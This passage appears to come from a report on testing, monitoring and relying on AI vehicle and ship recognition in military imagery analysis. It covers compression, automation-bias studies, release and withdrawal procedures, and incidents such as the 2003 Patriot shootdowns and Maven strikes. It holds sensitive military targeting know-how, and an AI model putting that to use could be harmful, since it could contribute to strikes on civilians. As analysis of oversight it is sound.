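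The open sea is an easier background than land, and the researchers excluded most of the difficult places: everything within a kilometre of the shore, areas with much sea ice, and places where the radar might show a fast car on a coastal road as an object in the water. These filters keep the queue short, but the software cannot find ships in the excluded areas, so the recall figures do not apply there.

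*GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images* (2024) describes software that first looks for candidate areas at 10-metre resolution, then examines each one at 2 metres. It discards any candidate smaller than 7,200 square metres, about the size of a football pitch. This minimum is reasonable for a building site, but a tank covers only 25 square metres. A coarse first step of this kind could therefore find a new military base but not the vehicles parked on it.

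### How compression affects recognition

Each cell of an uncompressed radar image takes up 64 bits. Compressing images reduces the load on the data link, but it can also add false alarms to the review queue. Chrabot (2026), in *Task-Based Evaluation of Raw Radar Data Compression*, tested a classifier for three vehicle types on 300 compressed MSTAR chips.

| Compression method | Bits per cell | Labelled correctly |
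|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 89.3% |
| JPEG2000, an image format | 3.9 | 89.7% |
| HEVC, a video format | 3.5 | 88.3% |
| HEVC | 1.4 | 48.0% |
| JPEG2000 | 1.0 | 57.7% |
| Block-adaptive quantization | 6.1 | 82.7% |
| Block-adaptive quantization | 4.1 | 58.3% |

JPEG2000 shrank the images to about a sixteenth of their size with no measurable loss of accuracy, but accuracy collapsed below about two bits per cell. At about four bits per cell, accuracy was about 31 points lower with block-adaptive quantization, which radar satellites use to compress raw echoes, than with JPEG2000. A buyer therefore has to test the actual compression method as well as the file size.

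Recall does not measure how many false detections a system produces. On a radar image with one-metre resolution, JPEG2000 compression at two bits per cell preserved 91 percent of the original detections but also produced about 150 new, false detections for every 100 original ones. Chrabot has not established why these appear. He compared each result with the detector's output on the uncompressed image, not with known vehicles, so some of the original detections were probably false too. He works for a company in this field, but he has published his test plan, code and corrections.

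*A PPO-Based Bitrate Allocation Conditional Diffusion Model for Remote Sensing Image Compression* (2026) reports a milder result for a compression method that uses a neural network to rebuild the image. Standard detectors found vehicles and buildings almost equally well in the original and rebuilt images, with scores differing by about 0.02 on average, on scales where 1 is roughly perfect. Averages like these can hide a few invented or missing vehicles, which matter more when real ones are rare.

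An on-board detector may also have to work with images not yet corrected for blur and noise. *Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) measured how such images affect three small ship detectors. Coarser resolution had the most consistent effect, while the effects of blur and noise depended on the detector and the resolution. The largest losses came from severe blur and noise together.

### Sending labels, chips or whole scenes

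Goudemant, Bobey and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction*, compared what a satellite could send after an on-board search for ships. They used 68 photographs of busy harbours, coasts and canals. The average scene contained 349 vessels and took up 1.3 gigabytes.

| What the satellite sends | Data per scene | Vessels the ground can see | Vessels lost |
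|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and positions | 0.004 MB | None, but 83% have a label | 17% |
| A chip around each detection | 37 MB | 83% | 17% |
| Every tile with a detection | 374 MB | 98% | 2% |
| Chips, plus the rest of the scene compressed 20 times | 100 MB | 83% in full quality, 17% compressed | 0% |
| The whole scene | 1,304 MB | 100% | 0% |

Sending tiles of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels misses few vessels in harbours because a tile there usually contains several, and detecting one is enough to send them all. On the open sea, where ships are often alone, Goudemant and colleagues expect tiles to miss about as many vessels as chips do. Tiles should also have little advantage over chips for a single tank hidden away from its unit.

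Sending chips plus a compressed background keeps every vessel somewhere in the image. But Goudemant and colleagues assumed the compression ratio and did not test whether anyone could recognise a ship after compression. Chrabot's results are a reason for caution, although they concern radar.

The onboard threshold should be lower than the threshold for the analysts' queue, because a false alarm only takes up space on the link, while a discarded target may be lost permanently. With chips, raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.30 increased the share of vessels lost from 17 to 24 percent. Analysts on the ground can still review what arrives in order of score, highest first.

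Testers also have to set this threshold on the version of the network that will fly. Goudemant and colleagues converted the network's calculations to 8-bit whole numbers so that it could run on a processor for satellites. At a threshold of 0.30, this reduced recall from 83.8 to 76.1 percent, while precision rose from 85.4 to 86.4 percent. An analyst who saw only the flags would have thought the converted network was a little better. Most of the missed vessels had merely received lower scores, so lowering the threshold to 0.10 recovered many of them.

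A crew can use more than one option during a mission. The aircraft or satellite can send labels at once over a slow link, then chips, and whole tiles when an analyst asks for them or a faster link becomes available. It should also send some randomly chosen tiles without detections, because analysts on the ground cannot otherwise audit what the software discards. In the harbour study, one uncompressed tile takes up 4.7 megabytes, about an eighth of the volume of all the chips from an average scene. An aircraft can also store the full images so that an auditor can search them for missed targets after the flight.

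## Deciding how far to rely on a label

When a chip appears on screen, the analyst has to decide how far to rely on the label beside it. Soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps practised this decision at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, in summer 2020, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). A program scanned satellite pictures, picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted the soldiers to confirm it. After they did, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

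The soldiers accepted a correct label, but this doesn't show that they used the software well. They might have recognised the tank without it, or they might have accepted the same label just as readily for a scrapped lorry.

### Accepting right labels and rejecting wrong ones

Appropriate reliance means accepting the machine's label when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong labels, and under-reliance is rejecting right ones. Suppose the software gives 800 right labels and 200 wrong ones, and an analyst rejects 80 of the right ones and accepts 60 of the wrong ones. The under-reliance rate is 80 in 800, or 10 percent, and the over-reliance rate is 60 in 200, or 30 percent. Dividing the 60 by all 1,000 labels would give 6 percent, which understates how often the analyst accepts a wrong label.

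The analyst might have made some of those 60 mistakes anyway. If 25 of them would have happened without a label, the software misled the analyst only 35 times. To find this out, an experimenter has to record the analyst's answer before showing the label, or test other analysts who see no labels.

An operator looking at the screen doesn't know which labels are right, so a sensible decision can still turn out wrong. If labels of a certain kind are right 95 percent of the time, accepting one is usually reasonable, although one in 20 will be wrong. Relying on a label appropriately therefore means giving it as much weight as its measured accuracy in similar conditions supports.

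*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, including favouring its output over contradictory information. An analyst makes an error of commission by confirming a bulldozer as a tank because the software labelled it one. If the analyst never looks at a real tank because the software didn't flag it, that is an error of omission, which is harder to notice because there is no label to reject.

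An analyst's stated trust in a system is an attitude, and it may not predict how much the analyst relies on the system in practice. Lee and See argue in *Trust in automation* that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand completely. However, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, gave 17 active-duty military aviators several simultaneous tasks in a simulator, with automation that was either 70 or 90 percent reliable. Neither the aviators' general willingness to trust technology nor their stated trust in this system predicted how much they used it. They followed its prompts more often when their mental workload was higher.

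A study of 17 people can easily miss a weak link between trust and reliance, and the aviators weren't reading images. Still, an analyst with 300 flags to clear before the end of a shift may accept labels she distrusts, and a supervisor who asks only about trust won't find out. It is safer to measure reliance directly, by recording which labels analysts accept.

### Soldiers at 84 percent and software at 60

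The best-known comparison of people and software on this task comes from the 18th Airborne Corps. According to figures that Bloomberg reported in 2024 and the Kyiv Independent later repeated, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, Maven about 60 percent, and Maven in snow only 30 percent. Developers have had years to retrain that software, so the figures do not show how well the current system performs. They are hard to interpret even for the version tested, because the metric and the test set were not published.

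The 30 percent figure for snow shows why. If the task was to choose between "tank" and "not a tank", with equal numbers of each, and the software was right 30 percent of the time, an analyst would do better by reversing every label. That seems unlikely, so the figure probably measures something else. It might be recall, meaning that the software flagged 30 percent of the tanks. If it also flagged 1 percent of other objects, a flag would multiply the odds that an object is a tank by 30, and an analyst should take every flag in snow seriously. But if the figure is precision, seven in ten flags were wrong.

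### What agreement between analyst and software is worth

Suppose the 84 and 60 percent are accuracies in a two-way choice. Tanks and other vehicles are equally common, the analyst and the software are each equally good at both, and their errors are independent. Before anyone looks at the software's answer, the odds that the analyst is right are 84 to 16, or 5.25 to 1. The software's odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. If both give the same answer, the odds multiply:

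$$\frac{0.84}{0.16}\times\frac{0.60}{0.40}=5.25\times1.5\approx 7.9$$

Odds of 7.9 to 1 are a probability of 89 percent. If the analyst and the software disagree, the analyst's odds are divided by 1.5 instead, which leaves 3.5 to 1, or 78 percent. If the software is right only 50 percent of the time, the second factor is 1, so the analyst is right 84 percent of the time whether or not the software agrees.

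When the analyst and this software disagree, the analyst is still more likely to be right, so the software should never change the analyst's answer on an average image. It can help choose which images to recheck. The two disagree on 43 percent of images, and those contain 60 percent of the analyst's errors. Rechecking the same number of images picked at random would cover only 43 percent of the errors.

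The analyst's 84 percent is an average, and some images are harder than others. On a blurred image where the analyst is right only 55 percent of the time, software that is right 60 percent of the time is slightly more likely to be right when the two disagree. But blur usually makes the software less accurate too, so the analyst needs to know how accurate it is on blurred images before deferring to it.

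There is no general accuracy at which software becomes useful, because how much it helps also depends on how good its user is and on whether the user and the software make the same mistakes. *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task* (Monfort, 2017) cites earlier reviews that put the threshold at about 70 percent reliability, but notes that this figure is an average over very different studies and needs more work before it is applied to finding vehicles.

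### When both make the same mistakes

A good decoy or a civilian lorry parked in a barracks can fool the analyst and the software at the same time. Throughout the table, the analyst is still right 84 percent of the time and the software 60 percent, but the overlap between their errors varies.

| Share of the analyst's errors that the software also makes | Right when both agree | Analyst right when they differ |
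|---|---|---|
| 40% (independent errors) | 89% | 78% |
| 65% | 84% | 84% |
| 80% | 82% | 89% |
| 100% | 79% | 100% |

At an overlap of about 65 percent, agreement between the analyst and the software does not change the chance that the analyst's label is right. Above that, agreement lowers the chance, because the images on which they agree include most of the analyst's errors. In the last row, the software is wrong whenever the analyst is, so the analyst is always right when they differ.

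An armed force can measure the overlap between its analysts' errors and the software's by having the analysts label the same test images, without seeing the software's answers, and counting the images that both get wrong. This overlap cannot be calculated from the two accuracy figures alone.

People seem to ignore this problem. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave AI predictions to professional radiologists. The radiologists treated the prediction as independent of what they had seen for themselves. They also gave it too little weight, and on average it did not improve their performance. They did perform better when given information about the patient that the AI did not have. For an imagery analyst, the equivalent might be a report of tank tracks on a nearby road, provided the software hasn't already used them.

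### Experiments with novices

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran the largest experiment on a military identification task, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, nearly all of them novices. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, the person answered, received advice from what was described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer.

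People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that when the advice came from an AI, people with the least background in AI changed their answers 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. They interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But the advice may have been right, so a changed answer does not necessarily show over-reliance. The estimate for people with the most background is also uncertain, because only 25 respondents answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

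The experimenters made the advice right or wrong at random, so it was right about half the time, no better than a coin toss. The respondents did little better, getting 53 percent of the practice aircraft right. The experiment therefore shows how easily advice sways people, but not whether they would learn to rely on a good aid.

In three experiments reported by Dzindolet and colleagues in 2003, university students searched pictures of terrain at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, for a camouflaged soldier. The students trusted their automated aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless someone had explained why it might err. Novices can therefore go from relying on an aid too much to relying on it too little after seeing a few errors. This is a particular risk with vehicle recognition software, because some of its mistakes look silly to a person.

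### Experiments with military users

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of rounds and the comparison group in 9.0 percent.

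Those percentages are shares of all rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. They roughly double when calculated only over the rounds with wrong advice. A statistical model in the study, fitted only to those rounds, gives 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 percent of rounds, and conclude that people are more prone to under-reliance than to over-reliance. This conclusion is doubtful because the counts probably include rounds in which a person's first answer already matched the correct advice, and keeping that answer was recorded as rejecting the advice. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer. But 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, would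 have received advice in about 524 rounds in total, and the reported count is 516. The public's total fits the same calculation.

There is stronger evidence that cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, but the cause is unclear. Cadets were better at the task, identifying 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly against the public's 52 percent, although they still followed wrong advice less often after adjusting for this. They also took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did, when AI tools were far more familiar. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The study also did not test errors of omission, which matter a great deal when software determines where analysts look.

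Experience doesn't always protect people from relying too much on automation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites one study in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's recommendation, and another in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones. An expert may be better at spotting a wrong label but also more used to relying on the system to raise an alarm.

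None of these experiments tested imagery analysts on vehicle labels, so the rates of over-reliance they measured shouldn't be used as estimates for an analyst cell. The cadets were the closest to analysts in occupation, and the radiologists were the closest in task.

### Telling analysts how accurate the software is

Of the possible safeguards, telling users how reliable the software is has the most direct evidence from military tasks. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands reported in 2009 on 24 people using a simulated aid that identified friendly soldiers by their transponders and labelled everyone else "unknown". The half who knew how reliable the aid was adjusted their decisions to its reliability better than the others did. Hollands, who works for Canada's defence research agency, later told Motherboard about experiments with a target-detection aid. Participants who knew which way the aid tended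 to err followed that tendency more. They also detected targets much better with the aid than without it, whichever way it erred.

People respond to a statement about reliability even when it is false. The cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the advice came from a source described as extensively tested and 4.6 percent of the time when it did not, although the advice was no more accurate. Old Dominion University's *Automation Trust Research Nets Winning Paper for Spain, Bliss* (2009) describes an experiment in which 41 participants followed an aid more when it was presented as an expert than as a novice. They were also more likely to confirm targets that the "expert" had falsely identified.

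An accuracy figure measured on summer grass can do harm if operators rely on it in snow. The screen should show the figure for the present conditions, or show that none is available. It should also show separate rates for missed tanks and false alarms.

### Looking at the image before the label

Analysts who see the label first may copy it, which makes their agreement with the software weaker evidence that the label is right. If the analyst from the two-way example copies the software's answer for 30 percent of images without looking at them, agreement rises from 57 to 70 percent of images, which a supervisor might take as a sign that the software has improved. But the analyst's accuracy falls from 84 to 77 percent, and the answers on which the analyst and the software agree are right only 76 percent of the time.

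An analyst who writes down an answer before seeing the label avoids this. Horowitz and Kahn's participants all did so, as did the cadets, but because nobody saw the advice first, the experiments can't show how much the order matters. The main reason to answer first is the arithmetic, but recorded first answers also let a supervisor measure over-reliance.

However, people who answer first may then defend that answer. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, more because they were overconfident in their own judgement than because they doubted the AI. An analyst working through a queue of flags also cannot be fully independent, because the software selected every chip in it. Mixing in some unflagged chips would help, but would add some review time.

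### Confidence scores, explanations and second reviews

The same fact-checking experiment found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. That saves time if confident predictions are nearly always right. With an overconfident system such as the Air Force's missile recogniser, analysts would put the least effort into labels that needed checking. A confidence score is therefore worth showing only if it is calibrated for the present conditions.

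Explanations have a mixed record. In the experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, explaining why the aid might err made students rely on it more, even when that wasn't warranted. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can encourage misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The review favoured designs that get people to verify the output themselves. For a radar label, the screen could show the chip beside a library image of the same vehicle type from the same angle, and beside the type that scored second. The analyst could then compare the images to check the label, but this design still needs testing with analysts.

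Having a second analyst review every image is expensive, but the software can reduce the number of images that need a second review. Suppose a second analyst, also right 84 percent of the time and with independent errors, reviews only the 43 percent of images on which the first analyst and the software disagree, and gives the final answer on those. Overall accuracy rises from 84 to 87 percent. Having both analysts review every image, with the software breaking ties, also gives 87 percent but requires more than twice as many second reviews.

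These gains shrink if the two analysts make the same mistakes, which is likely if they had the same training, and can vanish if the second analyst sees the first one's answer. The scheme also never rechecks images that the first analyst and the software both mislabel in the same way, such as images of good decoys. A supervisor should therefore also order a second review of some randomly chosen images on which the first analyst and the software agree.

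In one respect, checking labels becomes more necessary as the software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found people make more automation bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An analyst who has seen 200 correct labels in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. Adding a few deliberately mislabeled images would show whether analysts are still checking.

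### A procedure for one label

Suppose a radar image shows a vehicle beside a tree line, and the software labels it "T-72, 0.91". All the numbers below are invented.

1. **Read the chip with the label hidden.** The analyst writes down a type, or "cannot tell", and the features behind that answer. Here the analyst writes "T-72" because of the length of the hull and the position of the turret.
2. **Compare the conditions with the test report.** The analyst checks the sensor, depression angle, azimuth, season, ground and likely vehicle types against the tested cells. If the cell is empty, the label is a reason to look at the object but adds nothing to the estimate of what it is.
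3. **Look up the measured rates for those conditions.** The 0.91 is not one of them. In this case the software gives the label "T-72" to 80 percent of T-72s and to 10 percent of the other vehicles found in the area, so the label multiplies the odds by eight.
4. **Combine the evidence.** Other reporting suggests that one in five vehicles like this in the area is a T-72, which gives starting odds of 1 to 4. The label raises them to 2 to 1, or 67 percent. The analyst's own reading, with the 84 percent accuracy used above, would multiply them by another 5.25, giving 91 percent if the errors are independent. If the analyst has only repeated the software's evidence, the figure stays at 67 percent.
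5. **Look for something that could prove the label wrong.** A thermal image might reveal a decoy, and an image from last month might show that the object has never moved. A second radar image from nearly the same angle is less useful.
6. **Decide what the evidence is good enough for.** A 67 percent chance easily justifies sending a drone for another look. It is a poor basis for listing the object as a confirmed tank.

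If the same vehicle stood in snow, where nobody had tested the software, the analyst would drop the factor of eight. The starting odds and the analyst's own reading would then give 57 percent, and even that assumes the analyst reads radar images of snowy scenes as well as any others.

Few analysts have time to do this for every flag. Steps 1 and 2 are the most useful on a busy shift because they take the least effort and prevent the worst mistakes. Supervisors can prepare the rates for step 3 in advance, as a short table for each area and season.

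### Wording the judgement

US intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), which ties each expression of likelihood to a range of probabilities. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, published the directive. The director approved a revised version in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*.

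| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Of the two results in step 4, 67 percent translates into "likely" and 91 percent into "very likely". Unless tests have shown that the analyst and the software make different mistakes, "likely" is the safer choice. Copying the software's 0.91 into the report as "very likely" would be an error, even though one of the calculations happens to give the same number.

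The directive treats likelihood and confidence as separate things. Likelihood is the chance that the object is a T-72, while confidence describes how good the evidence for that estimate is. An analyst must not put both in the same sentence, because a reader could mistake one for the other. The directive also requires analysts to explain the causes of uncertainty, to distinguish information from judgement and to consider alternatives. For the vehicle by the tree line, a report might read:

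> A radar image shows a vehicle about seven metres long beside the tree line. It is likely a T-72. We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on one image, and the recognition software and the analyst may have misread the same features. The object could also be a T-62 or a decoy. A thermal image taken soon after the vehicle has moved would help rule out a decoy.

The report shouldn't say that the software "confirmed" the analyst's reading, since the software and the analyst used the same image. It should name the image and the software version, so that anyone who receives a second report of a T-72 at the same place can check whether it comes from new evidence or the same label.

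## Releasing, monitoring and withdrawing a system in use

An update can change which vehicles the software identifies correctly, so each version needs its own release decision. Someone also has to keep checking the software while analysts use it, and be ready to withdraw it.

### Deciding whether to release

Whoever decides on release compares the test results with a requirement written before the tests. For the invented T-72 recogniser, the requirement is the testable claim, with its two error rates and list of conditions. A developer who can rewrite the claim after seeing the results can make almost any system pass by dropping the conditions in which it failed. Narrowing the claim is legitimate only if the users are told.

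The developer tests first, because faults are easiest to fix at that stage, but a separate team should produce the results used to decide whether to release the system. That team needs its own images and a superior who gains nothing from an early release. Ordinary analysts should then use the software at their normal pace, since tests in a quiet laboratory don't show how they will handle 300 flags at the end of a shift.

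These tests cover software, people and procedures together. If a unit had two people checking each label during the test and later has only one, the result no longer applies, even if the software is the same.

The conditions of use should fit on one page. An invented sheet for the T-72 recogniser might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 4.2, as converted for the aircraft's processor |
| Tested on | Grass and bare soil, April to October, depression angles of 15 to 45 degrees |
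| Not tested on | Snow, edges of woods, vehicles under nets |
| Permitted use | Choosing which chips an analyst sees first |
| Forbidden use | Serving as the only evidence that an object is a target |
| Does not check | Who owns the vehicle, or whether map and target records are current |
| Expires | 1 November, or at the next retraining |

### American rules and the people who apply them

For major American weapons programmes, the independent tester is the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who reports to the defense secretary and not to the programme's managers. Operational testing means trying a system in realistic combat conditions with typical military users. In December 2024 the Pentagon issued DoD Manual 5000.101 on how to test AI-enabled and autonomous systems in this way.

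In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size, saying some of its work was redundant. The order did not change the legal duty to test, but a smaller office can examine fewer systems closely. Testing AI also takes more work than testing most equipment, because every retraining creates a new system to test.

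The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, announced a pilot in June 2024 to accredit AI models for that work by examining how developers had built and tested them. Such accreditation can screen out carelessly built models, but it can't replace the release sheet, because an accredited model may still have no test results for snow. These rules and staff numbers date from 2024 and 2025, so a unit should check for later changes before relying on them.

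In 2026 the deputy defense secretary wrote to Pentagon leaders that the Maven Smart System would become a program of record, which secures its place in the budget but does not establish its accuracy. International law is unlikely to add a test requirement soon. In November 2026 governments were deciding whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. The treaty would not cover Maven, because the UN definition includes only systems that both select and strike a target, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept, an American news site, and Airwars, a group that records civilian harm.

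### Late, partial and unreliable answers

Testers know what every image shows, but once a system is in use, it may take months to find out what an object was, and for most objects no one ever does. In a Pentagon report that became public in August 2026, the United States accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). If software had contributed to such a mistake, its developer might have retrained it many times before the mistake was confirmed.

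Official findings can also be wrong. US Africa Command, which runs American operations in Somalia, tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties there in 2018 and judged two of them credible, according to a document obtained by The Intercept (2019). The document and a former commander's remarks suggested that the command might be counting every man of military age killed in a strike as a combatant. Under that rule, if the software labelled a farmer's lorry as hostile and he died in the strike, the label would be recorded as correct. Africa Command later told The Intercept (2020) that it was reassessing several allegations because of evidence from Airwars.

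The command still counts far fewer civilian deaths in Somalia than Airwars does. Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي*, which relays a Guardian investigation, gives the command's count as six and Airwars' estimate as up to 170. An error rate would differ greatly depending on which count it used.

A reliable answer is useful for monitoring only if someone can connect it to a label. In February 2024 an American airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. Yet a military spokesperson told Airwars (2026) and The Independent that the military had "no way of knowing" whether specific strikes had used AI. A log would solve this if it recorded, for each label, the image, the software version, the score, the analyst's own answer and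 what happened next.

Strikes are a poor sample for monitoring because they leave out the labels that analysts rejected and the tanks that the software missed. It is better to pick some flagged and unflagged objects at random each week and check them with another sensor while they are still there.

### Alarms that work before the answers arrive

The simplest alarm compares the date, depression angle and map position that come with every image against the release sheet, and warns the analyst when an image falls outside it. This requires no statistics. If the sheet covers only summer, for example, the software will flag a snowy image taken in December, but it won't detect a new kind of camouflage that appears in June.

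Counting flags catches some of the other changes. In the earlier invented search, 100,000 chips a day produced 1,089 flags before the season changed and 3,057 after. If flags arrive independently, the daily count should vary by about 33 (the square root of 1,089), so a supervisor would easily notice the jump and the extra work it creates for analysts. If only recall fell, from 90 to 60 percent, the software would miss four times as many tanks, but the count would drop only from 1,089 to 1,059. That is within ordinary variation, so a supervisor who watched only the flag count would not notice the change.

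To notice missed targets, the unit needs some targets whose position it knows. Suppose its aircraft fly over 20 of its own parked vehicles every week, in different places, and an alarm goes off when the software misses six or more. If true recall is 90 percent, the chance of a false alarm is 1.1 percent a week, or about one every 20 months. If recall drops to 60 percent, the alarm has an 87 percent chance of going off in the first week. These figures assume that the misses are independent, so the vehicles shouldn't all be parked in one place. The unit's own vehicles may be easier to find than hidden enemy ones, but a sudden fall in recall on the unit's vehicles is still a good reason to pause and investigate.

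### What Maven's first weeks showed

When an alarm goes off, the usual remedy is to retrain the software on local images. The best-known example is Maven's first deployment, in late 2017. The software marked people, cars and types of building in video from ScanEagle drones at an undisclosed place in the Middle East. It identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time a few days into the trial and about 80 percent of the time after just over a week, according to a Defense One report republished by UAS Vision. By then the team had refined the algorithm six times.

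The developers had trained the software on thousands of hours of older drone video. Shanahan, the project's director, said the deployment site had more scrub, fewer buildings and animals that had not appeared in some of the videos. He considered the first five days of a deployment essential for adjusting the software. A cautious commander might conclude that analysts shouldn't rely on its labels during those days.

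The updates appear to have halved the error rate in little more than a week, which fits the earlier evidence that the first local images help most. However, the report doesn't give the number of objects, identify the test footage or define "correctly". A change in what the drone filmed could have produced the same rise in accuracy. To use invented figures, if the software was right about 90 percent of cars and 45 percent of people throughout, and cars went from a third of the objects to 78 percent a week later, its accuracy would rise from 60 to 80 percent without any improvement in the software. The team may also have measured the later figure on footage it had used for the updates.

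Manson's book on the project gives a much lower figure for the early software. Bot Mutiny reports that the first generation of models had a detection accuracy below 30 percent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 percent. This figure and the 60 percent could both be correct. If 100 objects appear in a video and the software marks 40 of them, 24 correctly, then 60 percent of its labels are right, but it has correctly identified only 24 percent of the objects.

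Analysts in the trial corrected wrong labels, which helped the software learn. Such corrections mostly concern objects the software has already marked. To improve recall as well, somebody has to watch part of the video without the software and mark everything in it.

### Testing again after every update

Retraining can also make a system worse at tasks it did well before. In Shaya's experiment, training the network on images of 30 vehicle types from a new angle made it worse at recognising the ten types for which it had no images from that angle. A regression test detects this by running the old and new versions on the same images and comparing their answers image by image.

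A comparison of the old and new versions has to show both the errors the update fixed and the errors it introduced. Suppose the old version labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly and the new one labels 920 correctly. The update may have fixed 20 labels and broken none, or fixed 100 and broken 80. In the second case, analysts who had learned where the old version tends to fail will meet 80 new errors in places where they used to trust the software.

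When a group of images is small, testers need a rule for deciding whether a worse result is due to the update or to chance. If an update corrects four labels among the woodland images and makes 12 others wrong, the chance of a split at least that bad is about 4 percent, assuming gains and losses are equally likely. That is worth investigating if woodland was the only condition tested. But with 480 combinations of conditions, a rule that gives a false warning 4 percent of the time would give about 19 for every harmless update. Testers can choose a few critical combinations in advance and apply a looser limit to the others.

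The regression images must stay out of training, and the tester has to add new ones from the field, or the test will keep measuring performance under last year's conditions. Six updates in eight days leave little time for this testing. An automated regression test might run overnight, but new trials with analysts take longer. A reasonable compromise is to release quick updates only for ordering the review queue until the slower tests are finished.

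### When to withdraw the software

A unit under pressure will find reasons to keep a failing system, so the release sheet should set out the triggers beforehand. Here are some invented ones:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Images from conditions outside the release sheet | Hide the type labels on those images and keep the boxes |
| Six or more of 20 known vehicles missed in a week | Stop letting the software choose what analysts see |
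| An update fails its regression test | Go back to the previous version |
| A wrong label contributes to an attack on civilians or friendly forces | Suspend all use in targeting and preserve the logs |
| Fewer reviewers than in the test | Reduce the number of targets until the reviewers can keep up |

Most of these responses remove only part of the system. Withdrawing all of it also has a drawback, because analysts go back to watching a small fraction of the imagery and will miss targets that even poor software would have found. Analysts also need regular practice working without the software. The power to suspend it should belong to somebody whose performance isn't measured by the number of targets.

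### Aircraft classified as missiles in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and a US Navy jet, killing its pilot. Both failures began when the system misidentified the aircraft, taking the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the Navy jet for a ballistic missile. The Patriot's software classified objects by how they moved on radar, using rules that engineers had written, so neither failure involved image recognition or a neural network.

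A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have had. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait* (2026) reports that the Tornado's transponder did not identify it as friendly, and that the battery's crew lacked sufficient training and a piece of equipment that might have prevented the shootdown.

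The broad rules were more dangerous because missiles were rare compared with coalition flights. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted nine ballistic missile engagements in a month with about 41,000 coalition flights. If the software had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms that month, in addition to the nine real engagements.

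### A vehicle that people had missed at Barisha

One night in October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Most surveillance was trained on the compound, but Maven's software detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) tells this story, which became public only with Manson's book in 2026. A farm worker named Barakat said he had been on his way home with two friends. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

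If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was treating it as hostile. Nobody has published the label or score that the commander saw, so it isn't clear how much the software contributed to that judgement. But if people had not spotted the vehicle themselves, they probably would not have attacked it without the detection. A monitoring programme that counts only correct detections would record this as a success, so the log has to track each object from detection to outcome.

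### An old record at Minab

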